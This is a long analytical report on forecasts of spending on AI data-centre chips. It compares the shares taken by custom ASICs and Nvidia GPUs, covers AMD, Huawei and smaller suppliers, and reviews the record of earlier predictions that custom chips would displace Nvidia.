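| Date | Forecaster | Its business | What the total covers | Total | ASIC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | TechInsights | Research | Accelerators and AI CPUs | $457 billion | 23% of accelerators |
| August 2025 | Dell'Oro | Research | GPUs and custom accelerators | $446 billion (2029) | Not given |
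| August 2025 | Omdia | Research | GPUs and other AI accelerators | $286 billion | Not given |
| December 2025 | AMD | Sells GPUs | Data centre chips | $1 trillion | 20–25% |
| January 2026 | TechInsights | Research | Accelerators and AI CPUs | Above $800 billion | Raised, not given |
| February 2026 | ARK | Manages funds | Data centre systems, with networking and storage | $1.4 trillion | Over a third of computing |
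| 2026 | Yole | Research | GPUs, ASICs, CPUs and FPGAs | $656 billion (2031) | At most 28% |
| July 2026 | Futurum | Research and marketing services | GPUs and XPUs | $842 billion | 28% |
| August 2026 | Bernstein | Advises investors | GPUs and ASICs, with memory | $500 billion (2027) | 20% |
| October 2026 | AMD | Sells GPUs | Accelerators | Nearly $1.5 trillion | Not given |
| November 2026 | SemiAnalysis | Research | Accelerators | $923 billion | Not given |

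### What the vendors gain from their forecasts

AMD benefits if investors expect a large market in which GPUs keep most of the sales. Its July 2026 presentation forecasts that the accelerator market will grow from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030. By October, Su was citing nearly $1.5 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD CEO Lisa Su Sees AI Inference Boom Fueling $1.5T Demand* (2026). Her estimate that ASICs will take 20 to 25% of the market would give them $280–350 billion of the July total, more than Futurum expects, even though Futurum gives them a larger share.

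AMD's largest forecast, a market of $2–3 trillion in 2030, covers more than accelerators. Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Spikes 6% After CFO Claims Total Addressable Market To Hit* (2026) quotes the figure from the chief financial officer, Jean Hu, who was updating an earlier estimate of about $2 trillion. In the July presentation, that earlier estimate includes CPUs and chips for PCs and embedded devices as well as accelerators.

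Broadcom has the opposite interest because it sells custom chips. Barchart's *Get Ready for ASIC Shipments to Triple With This Leading AI Stock* reports that chief executive Hock Tan's pay incentives depend on Broadcom's AI revenue passing $120 billion by 2030. He now expects almost twice that in fiscal 2028. Marvell, a smaller rival, projects up to $11 billion of ASIC revenue for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

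### Why dollar forecasts favour Nvidia

A forecaster who adds up chip sales records a TPU at the price Google pays Broadcom, and an Nvidia GPU at a price that includes Nvidia's much larger margin. Google's corresponding gain appears outside the chip market, as lower costs or higher cloud revenue. Economists call this a transfer-price problem. Goods that move within one company have no market price, and statistics usually record them at close to cost. Yole likewise attributes the small size of the ASIC market partly to the number of chips designed for internal use.

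The effect on the share is simple to calculate:

Custom share of spending = s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s))

Here s is the custom share of computing power shipped, and r is the price of merchant computing power divided by the price of custom computing power. For the GB200 and the TPU v7, r is 2.5 to 3.2. If custom chips supplied exactly half of the computing power and all merchant chips cost what Nvidia's do, then:

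At r = 2.5: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.25) = 29%

At r = 3.2: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.6) = 24%

If custom chips and GPUs each had half of the computing power, GPUs would therefore have about three-quarters of the sales. The formula is also consistent with Bernstein's figure of 10% for custom chips' share of spending in 2025. Custom chips had about a quarter of the computing power that year, which corresponds to 9 to 12% of spending under the formula.

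Bernstein's unit forecast shows the same price gap. The firm expects ASICs to make up about 45% of the AI chips packaged with CoWoS in 2026, but it puts their share by value at 10% for 2025 and 20% for 2027. If the value share for 2026 falls between those two, the average GPU costs between 3.3 and 7.4 times as much as the average ASIC. That fits the prices of individual chips, since a GB200 costs about three times as much as a TPU v7 and eight to ten times as much as a Trainium2.

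Futurum claims a bigger difference, with XPUs roughly 75% cheaper than equivalent GPU deployments. At that discount, $237 billion of XPUs would do as much work as $949 billion of GPUs, well over the $604.5 billion that Futurum expects buyers to spend on GPUs. But 75% is probably too high for a whole deployment, because by SemiAnalysis's rack prices the TPU v7 is only about 25 to 45% cheaper than the GB200 per H100e.

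A fall in Nvidia's prices would raise custom chips' share of spending even if sales of custom chips did not grow. If GPUs had 75% of spending and custom chips 25%, halving the price of every GPU would change the split to 60% and 40%, assuming sales volumes stayed the same. In practice, cheaper GPUs would also replace some custom chip orders, so custom chips' share of spending could rise while their share of computing power fell.

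SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators in November. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes the cuts mainly to falling prices, including lower margins at Nvidia, and secondarily to lower volumes. The new forecast of total spending is 19% below the previous one for 2027 and 41% below it for 2029. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Nvidia's data centre computing revenue by 22%, 39%, 56% and 66% over four years, but made only small cuts for Broadcom and Amazon's own chips.

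Those percentages imply a striking limit on Nvidia's share. No year's total fell by more than 41%, so the previous forecast for 2030 was at most $923 billion ÷ 0.59, or $1,564 billion, and the cut was at most $641 billion. If the 66% applies to 2030 and SemiAnalysis did not raise its forecast for anyone else:

Nvidia's previous 2030 revenue: at most $641 billion ÷ 0.66 ≈ $971 billion

Nvidia's new 2030 revenue: at most 0.34 × $971 billion ≈ $330 billion, or 36% of $923 billion

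GPUs receive well over half of spending in every other split in the table. The 36% comes from a second-hand summary, and the Nvidia revenue figure and the total may cover different products, so it is weak evidence for the exact share. It still suggests that Nvidia's future margin matters as much to a dollar forecast as the number of chips it sells.

### Memory, networking and finished systems

The custom share also depends on what the forecaster includes in the price. The table shows five ways of counting the same chips in one market, where custom chips account for 25% of chip spending.

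| What the forecaster counts | Custom share |
|---|---|
| Chips with their memory | 25% |
| The same, except that custom chips' memory drops out | 14% |
| Suppliers' AI revenue, including networking | About 28% |
| Finished racks | About 38% |
| Chips, with all custom chips valued at an outside customer's price | 29% |

The custom share falls most when forecasts leave out memory that customers buy directly. Bernstein puts the ASIC market at $140–160 billion in 2028 and attributes about half of that to high-bandwidth memory. Design partners' revenue usually includes this memory, but Bernstein warns that rising prices give customers more reason to buy it directly, as Google does for the TPU 8t. If all custom customers did so, a forecast that measured the custom market by design partners' revenue alone would omit about half of it, while Nvidia's revenue would still include memory.

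Until customers switch, more expensive memory has the opposite effect and inflates the custom share of spending, because memory is a large part of an ASIC's price. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, a primer for 2026, forecasts that average ASIC prices will rise by 75 to 100% while the number of chips grows by more than 50%. Part of such a price increase reflects larger chips with more computing power, and part reflects higher costs. Futurum avoids counting memory twice. Its $1.2 trillion total is the sum of its figures for GPUs, XPUs, CPUs and off-chip memory, and excludes the $197.6 billion of high-bandwidth memory, presumably because the chip prices include it.

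Using company revenue to forecast spending raises the custom share slightly, because that revenue includes networking equipment. Tan expects networking to make up 30% of Broadcom's AI revenue, compared with 15 to 20% at Nvidia. Barchart reports that custom accelerators accounted for $53 billion, or 73%, of an earlier $73 billion AI order backlog at Broadcom. Some of Broadcom's networking equipment connects Nvidia GPUs, so the 28% in the table overstates the custom share.

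Using the cost of finished racks changes the result more. A TPU v7 costs about twice as much per H100e in a finished rack as it does on its own, but a GB200, whose usual price already covers some server parts, costs only 10 to 15% more. The cooling, boards and cabling cost similar amounts for both kinds of chip and make Nvidia's margin a smaller share of the total. This may be one reason why ARK, which counts servers, gets a higher ASIC share than the firms that count chips.

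Sales to outsiders have a smaller effect at current prices. Downing and Soja put the full cost of a TPU v7, including electricity, at $1.28 an hour. SemiAnalysis assumed that Anthropic rents one for $1.60, 25% more. A forecaster who values TPUs at the outside price would count more dollars for the same hardware. One who added together Broadcom's sale to Google and Google's sale to a customer would count each chip twice. Google could charge outsiders considerably more and still undercut Nvidia, so this effect could grow as it sells more.

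Whether forecasters count Huawei's chips as custom affects the custom share of spending, as it does the share of units. Yole includes Huawei's chips and Intel's Gaudi among ASICs, and Downing defines custom silicon as anything that is not a GPU, though he concedes that Nvidia's deal with Groq has blurred the distinction. Excluding these merchant chips would lower both forecasters' custom shares.

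### How quickly the forecasts have changed

Forecasters have revised their estimates of total spending far more than their estimates of the split between custom and merchant chips. In 2024 Omdia expected the market to reach $151 billion in 2029, according to Evertiq's *AI data center chip demand to reach $151bn in 2029*. A year later it expected $207 billion in 2025 alone and $286 billion in 2030. At the pace of its quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's annual revenue from computing products would already about equal that 2030 forecast. AMD's forecast went from $500 billion for 2028 to $1 trillion for 2030, and then to $1.4 trillion for accelerators alone. TechInsights' *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* (2025) forecast that the market would pass $500 billion by 2029, and two months later the firm brought that date forward by a year.

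Rising prices account for part of this growth. TechInsights expects the market to grow 35% a year in value and 18% in volume, which implies that the average chip's price rises about 14% a year. SemiAnalysis's November revision was downward and also reflects weaker demand. EconoTimes cites slower growth in new revenue at frontier developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centre capacity.

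Broadcom's latest targets suggest that several forecasts of custom chip spending are too low. Its forecast for fiscal 2028 implies about $160 billion in revenue from custom accelerators, excluding networking. TechInsights' 2025 forecast was only $104 billion for all ASICs in 2030. Broadcom alone would account for all of the $140–160 billion that Bernstein forecasts for 2028, leaving nothing for Amazon's other suppliers, MediaTek or Huawei. Even if Broadcom's accelerator revenue stopped growing after 2028, it would equal 20% of the $796 billion that SemiAnalysis expects buyers to spend on accelerators in 2029, before counting any other designer's custom chips. If Broadcom meets its target, Su's forecast of a 20 to 25% custom share is probably too low for 2030, unless the market grows as large as AMD expects.

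## AMD, Huawei and other merchant suppliers

Tracking where accelerator sales go requires at least four groups: Nvidia, other merchant suppliers outside China, Chinese merchant suppliers, and custom chips. Many forecasts use only two, either GPUs and ASICs or Nvidia and everyone else, which makes it look as if custom chips gain whatever Nvidia loses. DIGITIMES's October forecast has enough detail for a rough four-way split. The table shows each group's share of units, with the 2026 shares calculated from the growth rates that udn reports.

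| Supplier | 2026 | 2027 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 49% | 35% | −14 |
| Google and Amazon | 31% | 41% | +10 |
| Other GPUs, mainly AMD's | 5% | 6% | +1 |
| Huawei | 8% | 8% | under +1 |
| All others, including Microsoft, Meta, Cambricon and Chinese cloud companies | 7% | 10% | +3 |

Google and Amazon gain about 70% of the share that Nvidia loses. The last row mixes custom and merchant chips, including about 1.56 million Chinese chips in 2027 that could be either. The 2027 split is therefore 35% for Nvidia, about 6% for other merchant chips outside China, 8 to 14% for Chinese merchant chips and 45 to 51% for custom chips.

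DIGITIMES attributes Nvidia's lower share partly to Google's and Amazon's custom chips. It also gives three other reasons: limits on Nvidia's sales in China, competition from AMD, and the rising cost of complete racks.

### AMD's target for 2030

AMD is the largest merchant supplier outside China after Nvidia. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November 2025 that AMD saw a "very clear path" to a double-digit share of the data-centre AI market within three to five years, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* (2025). She expected AI revenue to grow by an average of 80% a year. In the $1.4 trillion accelerator market that AMD forecast in July 2026 for 2030, a 10% share would be:

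0.10 × $1.4 trillion = $140 billion a year

AMD's total revenue was $34.6 billion in 2025, according to AMD (2026), but it doesn't regularly publish its AI revenue. TechRadar's *AMD says it will outsell Intel for the first time* (2026) reports that AMD expects data-centre revenue of about $12.8 billion in the last quarter of 2026, with AI products outselling server CPUs "by a wide margin". AI products should therefore bring in more than half of that, which is over $6.4 billion for the quarter, or about $26 billion a year. The quarterly figure is roughly 5% of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for its next quarter, and AMD would need up to 5.5 times the annual figure to reach $140 billion.

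AMD's plans for 2027 would close part of the gap. Su expects total revenue to rise by more than 80% that year (Hindustan Times, *AMD forecasts $17 billion fourth-quarter revenue*, 2026), and data centres should provide more than 80% of that total (Tom's Hardware, *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*, 2026). Revenue in 2026 is about $52 billion, so data centres would bring in at least $75 billion in 2027. If AI products make up half of that, they would earn about $38 billion, or nearly 8% of the $500 billion that Bernstein expects buyers to spend on accelerators that year. The true share would be somewhat lower, because AMD's figure includes racks and Bernstein's covers only chips and memory.

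A 10% share in 2030 is therefore plausible if AMD meets its 2027 forecast. The $140 billion is less certain because it also requires the market to grow as large as AMD expects. In the $923 billion market that SemiAnalysis forecasts, 10% would be $92 billion.

One weak product can easily set AMD back. Epoch AI estimates that AI GPUs fell from about half of AMD's data-centre revenue at the end of 2024 to about 30% in the second quarter of 2025. US export controls had stopped sales of the MI308, AMD's chip for China, and demand for the MI325X was weak. Sales recovered when the MI350 series arrived. AMD plans new generations for 2027 and 2028, according to S&P Global (2026), but hasn't announced the chips it would sell in 2030.

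### Agreements with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

AMD's three largest announced agreements are with companies that also use custom chips:

- OpenAI plans to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to AMD (2025).
- Meta agreed in February 2026 to buy up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years, as Hindustan Times reports.
- Anthropic plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts, according to AMD (2026).

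Su told the UBS conference that each gigawatt would bring AMD "double-digit billion" revenue. Assuming $10 billion or $20 billion per gigawatt, the agreements would be worth:

At $10 billion: 6 × $10 billion + $60 billion + 2 × $10 billion = $140 billion

At $20 billion: 6 × $20 billion + $60 billion + 2 × $20 billion = $220 billion

At the lower price, AMD would earn from all three agreements over several years what it needs to earn in 2030 alone. The amounts for Meta and Anthropic are also upper limits. AMD would need much larger orders from these customers, or many more customers, to reach its target.

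AMD has also used shares and cash to support these deals. It gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy AMD shares at set prices) for up to 10% of the company, tied to commercial and technical milestones. Meta can also buy up to 10%. DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* (2026) reports that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and $1 billion in a Meta share issue. The orders are therefore weaker evidence than ordinary purchases that customers prefer AMD's chips. However, customers that own AMD shares have a reason to keep buying from it.

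These sales could displace either Nvidia's GPUs or custom chips. All three customers can use custom chips instead, so a delay to AMD's racks could increase orders for those as well as for Nvidia's GPUs. AMD could also make chips that fit neither category well. Su said at the UBS conference that AMD would combine its own designs with a customer's in "semi-custom" chips, though she didn't want to build any ASIC a customer asked for.

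### Helios in late 2026

Most of this depends on Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, which links 72 MI455X GPUs and competes with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. AMD shipped the first racks for revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have brought their first racks online, but deployment is at an early stage. Hindustan Times describes Meta's initial systems as under test and expects a larger production increase in the fourth quarter. Oracle's first deployment is for 50,000 GPUs, or about 700 racks.

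Unit shares understate how much computing power Helios could add. AMD rates the MI455X at 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 10 H100e if that figure excludes sparsity, compared with 2.3 for a TPU v7. Some Taiwanese analysts expect AMD to ship at most 1.08 million GPUs in racks in 2027, which would supply up to about 11 million H100e. That is more than a third of the world's computing power in mid-2026, though the GPUs would be only about 4% of the chips in DIGITIMES's forecast. Even if AMD made every GPU that Nvidia doesn't, its share of those chips would be about 6%.

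AMD has no comparable advantage over Nvidia's new chips. By its own comparison, a Helios rack is only 15% faster than a Vera Rubin rack at 8 bits. AMD also claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar, but it has an interest in the result. Its rated speeds need the same caution as other vendors'. The MI455X has a rated 4-bit peak of 40,000 trillion operations per second, but AMD measured about half of that.

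### Huawei, Cambricon and Chinese cloud companies

Chinese suppliers' chips add more to unit counts than to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, totaling 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Most were 910Cs, at almost 0.8 H100e each, and the rest were 910Bs, at about 0.35. Other estimates of shipments vary widely. The US Commerce Department put them at just 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had previously imported memory and TSMC-made silicon, so past shipments may overstate what it can produce from Chinese parts alone.

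DIGITIMES expects 2.1 million chips from Huawei in 2027. If they were as fast as the 910C, they would supply about 1.6 million H100e, the same as 160,000 of AMD's MI455Xs. Newer Ascends could raise this total considerably, but Huawei's share of computing power would still be much smaller than its 8% share of units.

Cambricon, a Beijing company that also sells its chips to others, is growing fast from a much smaller base. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 25,000 of its Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, and it reportedly targets 500,000 accelerators for 2026. Each Siyuan 590 provides only about 0.26 H100e of computing power, so the 2025 sales added fewer than 30,000 H100e. The average price was about $8,500, or nearly $33,000 per H100e, which is at least twice the GB200's price per H100e. Chinese chips' share of spending can therefore also overstate their share of computing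 power.

The Chinese cloud companies' own chips are the hardest to count. If Cambricon ships 500,000 of the 1.56 million non-Huawei Chinese chips in 2027, the other 1.06 million or so would come from cloud companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance and from smaller designers. DIGITIMES expects the cloud companies' shipments to more than double that year. These are custom chips, but their growth is weak evidence of whether American buyers are leaving Nvidia.

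### How losing China lowers Nvidia's world share

Export restrictions can reduce Nvidia's share even if Western buyers order as much as before. Nvidia's main chip for China from early 2024 to April 2025 was the H20, a weaker version of the H100. Epoch AI estimates that it brought in about 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue. The H20 sold for around $12,000, less than half the price of an H100, and has only about 15% of an H100's computing power. It therefore made up roughly a quarter of the GPUs Nvidia sold but only about 5% of their computing power.

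The table shows how losing those sales would change Nvidia's world share. The starting shares are close to Nvidia's actual shares at the end of 2025, and sales outside China are assumed to stay the same.

| Measure | Before | Chinese buyers switch fully to local chips | Chinese buyers buy nothing instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 50% | 38% | 43% |
| Dollars | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| Computing power | 65% | 62% | 64% |

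Nvidia's share would fall by up to 12 points measured in units, but by at most about three points measured in computing power. If Chinese buyers bought nothing instead, the custom share would rise slightly even with no more custom chips, because the total would be smaller. If they switched to chips designed by Chinese cloud companies, the custom share would rise further, even with no change in Western orders.

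Cambricon's accounts suggest that many buyers did switch. One customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue in 2024. In 2025, the year the United States blocked H20 exports, Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold and four new large buyers entered its top five. Epoch AI thinks the ban probably contributed, although demand for AI chips was also growing quickly. The effect could partly reverse if Nvidia regained access to China. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell the H200 there in 2026, and each H200 would provide more computing power than an H20.

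### Smaller suppliers and Nvidia's deal with Groq

The remaining merchant suppliers are too small to change the global split much. Intel forecast sales of 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips for 2025, each equivalent on paper to about one H100e. That would have been at most 2.5% of the more than 10 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the main designers sold that year, and Epoch AI doubts that Intel sold that many. The start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova have published little about their shipments. Epoch AI doesn't name Qualcomm in its overview of smaller suppliers, and considers companies outside that list likely to be less established. Unless one of these companies grows very quickly, the non-Nvidia merchant share outside China in 2030 will depend mostly on AMD.

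Small suppliers can still influence what the leaders sell. Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, about 0.25% of what Nvidia earned from AI chips. Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq was reportedly worth about $20 billion, 40 times Groq's revenue forecast, and any chips Nvidia sells using Groq's design will count toward Nvidia's market share.

AMD is instead working with Cerebras, which also has a major agreement with OpenAI. In their joint system, AMD's GPUs process the prompt and Cerebras's wafer-sized chip writes the answer, the step where memory speed matters most. The Cerebras chip has only 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, about a tenth as much memory as AMD's MI455X GPU, but can read it about 900 times as fast. AMD says the combination can produce up to five times as many tokens per kilowatt at very high response speeds. Cerebras remains a separate supplier, so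 its chips count towards the smaller merchants' share.

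## Earlier predictions that custom chips would displace Nvidia

Forecasters have predicted since about 2016 that specialised chips would take much of Nvidia's market, and several of their deadlines have passed. Most of the early forecasts are for ASICs in general, including both Google's TPU and the chips that start-ups hoped to sell to any buyer.

### Google's first TPU

Google revealed the TPU in May 2016, after running it in its data centres for about a year. Feldman (2016), writing for the supercomputer-ranking site TOP500, thought such chips wouldn't upend the market, "at least not yet". But he thought the largest internet companies might eventually bypass chipmakers, as they had bypassed server makers by designing their own servers.

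In April 2017, Google published *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues), which reported that the TPU ran Google's inference work 15 to 30 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU, with 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. The chip could not train models, and Google kept buying GPUs for training.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied within days that the K80 was out of date. By his figures, reported in *Nvidia responds to Google TPU benchmarking comparison* (Tyson, 2017), Nvidia's newer P40 was 26 times as fast at inference as the K80's generation, and the TPU was 13 times as fast as a K80. That would make the P40 twice as fast as the TPU. The TPU still had about double the P40's peak integer speed and used little power. The K80 was a fair comparison for 2015, when Google deployed both chips, but the result was a poor guide to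 how the TPU would compare with later GPUs.

### Forecasts and results

In late 2017, Deloitte's *Hitting the accelerator* forecast chip sales for 2018. *Artificial-intelligence hardware* (Batra, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) gave McKinsey's forecast for 2025. Tractica's *Deep Learning Chipset Shipments to Increase to 2.9 Billion Units Annually* (2019) covered phones and other devices as well as data centres. Gartner (2023) predicted that custom chips would replace GPUs for many AI workloads but set no date.

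The bank Mizuho was more favourable to Nvidia in July 2023, according to *NVIDIA stock could hit $769 on ~$300 billion AI opportunity by 2027* (2023). TechInsights made the most recent of these forecasts in its report on the fourth quarter of 2024, where it expected ASIC shipments to catch up with GPU shipments by 2026.

| Forecaster | Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, late 2017 | Machine-learning chips sold to data centres | FPGAs and ASICs above 25% by the end of 2018 | Unknown, but plausible |
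| Batra and colleagues, 2018 | Data-centre training, probably in dollars | ASICs about half by 2025 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Batra and colleagues, 2018 | Data-centre inference, probably in dollars | CPUs 50% and ASICs 40% by 2025 | Wrong |
| Tractica, 2019 | Revenue, including devices | ASICs largest by 2025 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Mizuho, 2023 | Dollars | Nvidia about 75% in 2027 | Due in 2027; close to current forecasts |
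| Gartner, 2023 | None stated | Custom chips replace GPUs for many workloads | No deadline |
| TechInsights, on late 2024 | Chips shipped | ASICs level with GPUs by 2026 | One or two years early |

Batra and colleagues at McKinsey expected the data-centre training market to be "about evenly divided" between ASICs and GPUs by 2025, with a small role for FPGAs. They don't define the shares, but they probably meant shares by dollar value, because they built their estimates from server numbers and average chip prices.

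No one publishes a breakdown of training spending by chip type, but Bernstein estimates that ASICs made up only 10% of all accelerator spending in 2025. Even if ASICs did no inference, they could have had half of the training market only if training took at most 20% of spending. Because TPUs do a lot of inference, training's share would have had to be even lower. The forecast would have been much closer in units, because Nvidia had only about half of all accelerators at the end of 2025.

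McKinsey's inference forecast was further off, since it left at most 10% of the market for GPUs. According to TechInsights, GPUs brought in about $90 billion in 2024 and data-centre CPUs about $23 billion, including CPUs that did no AI work. If those CPUs had made up half of the inference market, GPUs' 10% would have been less than $5 billion, and nearly all GPU revenue would have had to come from uses other than inference.

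Batra and colleagues also underestimated how well custom chips would sell. In their chart of the 2025 market for AI computing chips, the largest segment is $9–10 billion and no other exceeds $5 billion, so data centres could account for at most $15 billion. Google and Amazon spent more than that on their own chips that year, about $16–17 billion. Custom chips still had a small share because Nvidia took in nearly $200 billion.

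Tractica's forecast mainly covered other products. eeNews Europe reports that the firm's previous edition expected phones, cars and other devices to make up more than 75% of the market. Tractica predicted a total market of $72.6 billion in 2025, well under half of what Nvidia earned from AI chips alone that year, so ASICs are very unlikely to have had the largest share.

Deloitte's prediction may well have come true, but mostly because of FPGAs. Deloitte forecast sales of more than 500,000 GPUs, 200,000 FPGAs and 100,000 ASICs, and nearly all the ASICs could have been TPUs. FPGAs then declined, and by 2024 they accounted for less than 2% of spending on data-centre processors.

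### The expected catch-up in 2026

TechInsights was much closer than McKinsey. For every 100 GPUs shipped in 2026, DIGITIMES's figures imply about 85 ASICs and JPMorgan's about 69. AI Brief (2026), a newsletter, reports that TrendForce expects ASIC shipments to grow 44.6% in 2026 and GPU shipments 16.1%. The number of ASICs per GPU would therefore rise by about a quarter in a year (1.446 ÷ 1.161 ≈ 1.25). If that pace continued, the number of ASICs per 100 GPUs would be:

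Starting from DIGITIMES's figure: 85 in 2026, 106 in 2027

Starting from JPMorgan's figure: 69 in 2026, 87 in 2027, 108 in 2028

Both firms actually expect faster ASIC growth than this, with the crossover in 2027. DIGITIMES's ASIC figures include Huawei's merchant chips.

The result also depends on counting chips rather than servers. TrendForce, which counts servers, doesn't expect ASICs to catch up with GPUs by 2030. TechInsights' *2026 Compute Outlook Report* still describes GPUs as dominant in 2026, with custom chips gaining share.

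### Forecasts that favoured Nvidia

Few analysts published a number for the opposite view, that Nvidia would keep nearly the whole market. Mizuho came closest, putting Nvidia's share at more than 90% in 2023 and forecasting 75% for 2027, which it called conservative. These shares must be in dollars, because Mizuho expected Nvidia to earn about $300 billion in a market of just over $400 billion. If ASICs take 20% of spending in 2027, as Bernstein expects, and AMD takes about 8%, Nvidia will have roughly 72%.

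Mizuho's forecast looks too low. By early 2025, the bank had lowered its forecast of Nvidia's 2027 AI revenue to $259 billion, according to Zafar in *NVIDIA Can Earn $259 Billion In AI Revenue By 2027, Believes Analyst*. By mid-2026, Nvidia's computing products were already bringing in about $284–304 billion a year.

An earlier estimate from Nvidia was too high. Deloitte reports that Nvidia told investors in 2017 that the market for training and inference hardware would reach $26 billion by 2020. Nvidia's whole data-centre business took in $6.7 billion in its fiscal year to January 2021, and no rival sold nearly enough to make up the difference.

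An assumption of no change can stand in for the missing forecasts. Someone who assumed in 2023 that Nvidia would keep about 90% of accelerator spending would have been right in 2025. Someone who assumed in early 2024 that the split of computing power would stay the same would have been nearly right about Nvidia two years later, but would have missed custom chips' gain in share. The same assumption about unit shipments may soon be badly wrong, because DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share to fall sharply in 2027.

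### Why the predictions missed

The predictions failed mainly because demand surged after ChatGPT. Gartner published its prediction on 22 August 2023. The next day Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled to $13.5 billion, while analysts had expected about $11 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Gartner had forecast 2024 revenue of $67.1 billion for all AI chips, including those in phones and cars, but data-centre GPUs alone brought in about $90 billion that year.

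The surge favoured Nvidia because buyers wanted chips immediately. A company without its own design would have needed two or three years to produce one, and Google rented out TPUs but did not sell them. Nvidia gained on Google for much of 2023. Gartner (2024) was more cautious the following May, presenting hyperscalers' chips mainly as a way to improve efficiency and cut costs.

AI models also changed. Jouppi and colleagues tested six programs that represented 95% of Google's inference work, and none was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Other Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017, two months after the TPU results appeared. Each of the six programs had between 5 million and 100 million weights, while OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Even at 8 bits per weight, GPT-3 would have filled the memory of more than 20 first-generation TPUs.

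GPUs handled transformers well because these models consist mostly of large matrix multiplications and because researchers could program new operations in CUDA. Google's later TPUs also ran transformers well, so the shift to transformers explains why the first TPU became outdated quickly, but not why Nvidia kept its lead over Google.

Meanwhile, Nvidia adopted the main idea behind the TPU. The V100, described in Feldman's *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (2017), was the first Nvidia GPU with Tensor Cores. Nvidia launched it a month after Google published its TPU results. Deloitte cites claims that the Volta generation was 12 times as fast as its predecessor at training and six times as fast at inference. Batra and colleagues expected GPUs to become more specialised but still to lose about half of the training market.

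Nvidia also moved into networking, which Batra and colleagues at McKinsey had left out of their growth estimates because they expected it to offer chip companies relatively little. Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, for about $7 billion in 2020. Networking now makes up 15 to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or $13–18 billion in the quarter to July 2026. That is about as much as McKinsey expected all AI computing chips for data centres to bring in over the whole of 2025.

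Most of the challengers failed or arrived late. Deloitte expected Intel's Nervana chip and Fujitsu's Deep Learning Unit to launch in 2018, but noted that none of the start-ups seemed to be selling in commercial volumes. By May 2019, Tractica was reporting delays to the larger ASICs. Intel dropped the Nervana line in early 2020 in favour of chips from Habana Labs, but sales of Habana's Gaudi accelerators later fell short of their target.

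Graphcore, a British start-up, relied on a large amount of on-chip memory. Batra and colleagues warned in 2018 that such memory was too expensive for most applications. Language models then grew too large to fit in one chip's memory, and SoftBank bought the company in 2024.

Nervana and Graphcore had to persuade outside customers to leave CUDA, whereas Google could use TPUs in its own products. The failures of Nervana and Graphcore are therefore better evidence about merchant ASICs than about custom chips.

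### Which of these causes still hold

Rapid growth no longer favours Nvidia in the same way. Google already had chips in production and has gained share since 2024, even though total shipments have grown quickly. Another sudden surge in demand would still help whichever supplier had spare memory and packaging capacity, which could again be Nvidia.

A new model design remains a risk for custom chips, though Google and OpenAI reduce it by designing models and chips together. Some custom chip projects still run late, as Meta's did in 2026, but Google's TPU has been in production for more than a decade.

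Nvidia still adopts rivals' ideas, most clearly in its deal with Groq. As TrendForce describes it in udn's *TrendForce：2030年ASIC將占整體AI server的出貨比例近40%*, Vera Rubin systems read the prompt and handle attention, which needs a large memory, and Groq-based chips generate the tokens, the step where delay matters most. Samsung makes these chips, and Nvidia planned to ship them in the second half of 2026 and to include a faster version in its later Feynman generation. If the combination works as intended, Nvidia will be selling its own specialised inference chip, much as it built matrix units into its GPUs in 2017.

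### How much the record should count against current forecasts

The poor record of earlier predictions is weaker evidence against today's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 than it first appears, because early forecasters relied on how specialised chips performed in tests, while current forecasters can use orders, reserved factory capacity and several quarters of large deliveries. Some recent forecasts of ASIC sales have also been too low. TechInsights has raised its forecast, and Counterpoint Research significantly revised its forecast of 2026 volumes in December 2025, mainly because of Google's TPU expansion.

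However, orders for custom chips can't show how many GPUs Nvidia will sell, which is what McKinsey and Gartner misjudged most. Omdia made a similar mistake as recently as August 2025, when it expected growth to slow. In March 2026, Nvidia doubled its revenue target for Blackwell and Rubin chips over 2025–2027 to $1 trillion, according to TrendForce (2026).

JPMorgan expects ASICs to make up 55% of accelerators shipped in 2028. If every one of those ASICs arrived but GPU shipments were 50% higher than expected, the ASIC share would be:

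55 ÷ (55 + 1.5 × 45) = 45%

Custom chips would then have met their forecast and still be in the minority. Forecasters should give the record of earlier predictions more weight when forecasting 2030, because buyers have published few orders for that year and sales of both kinds of chip are uncertain.

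## Converting units and dollars into computing power, and a range for 2030

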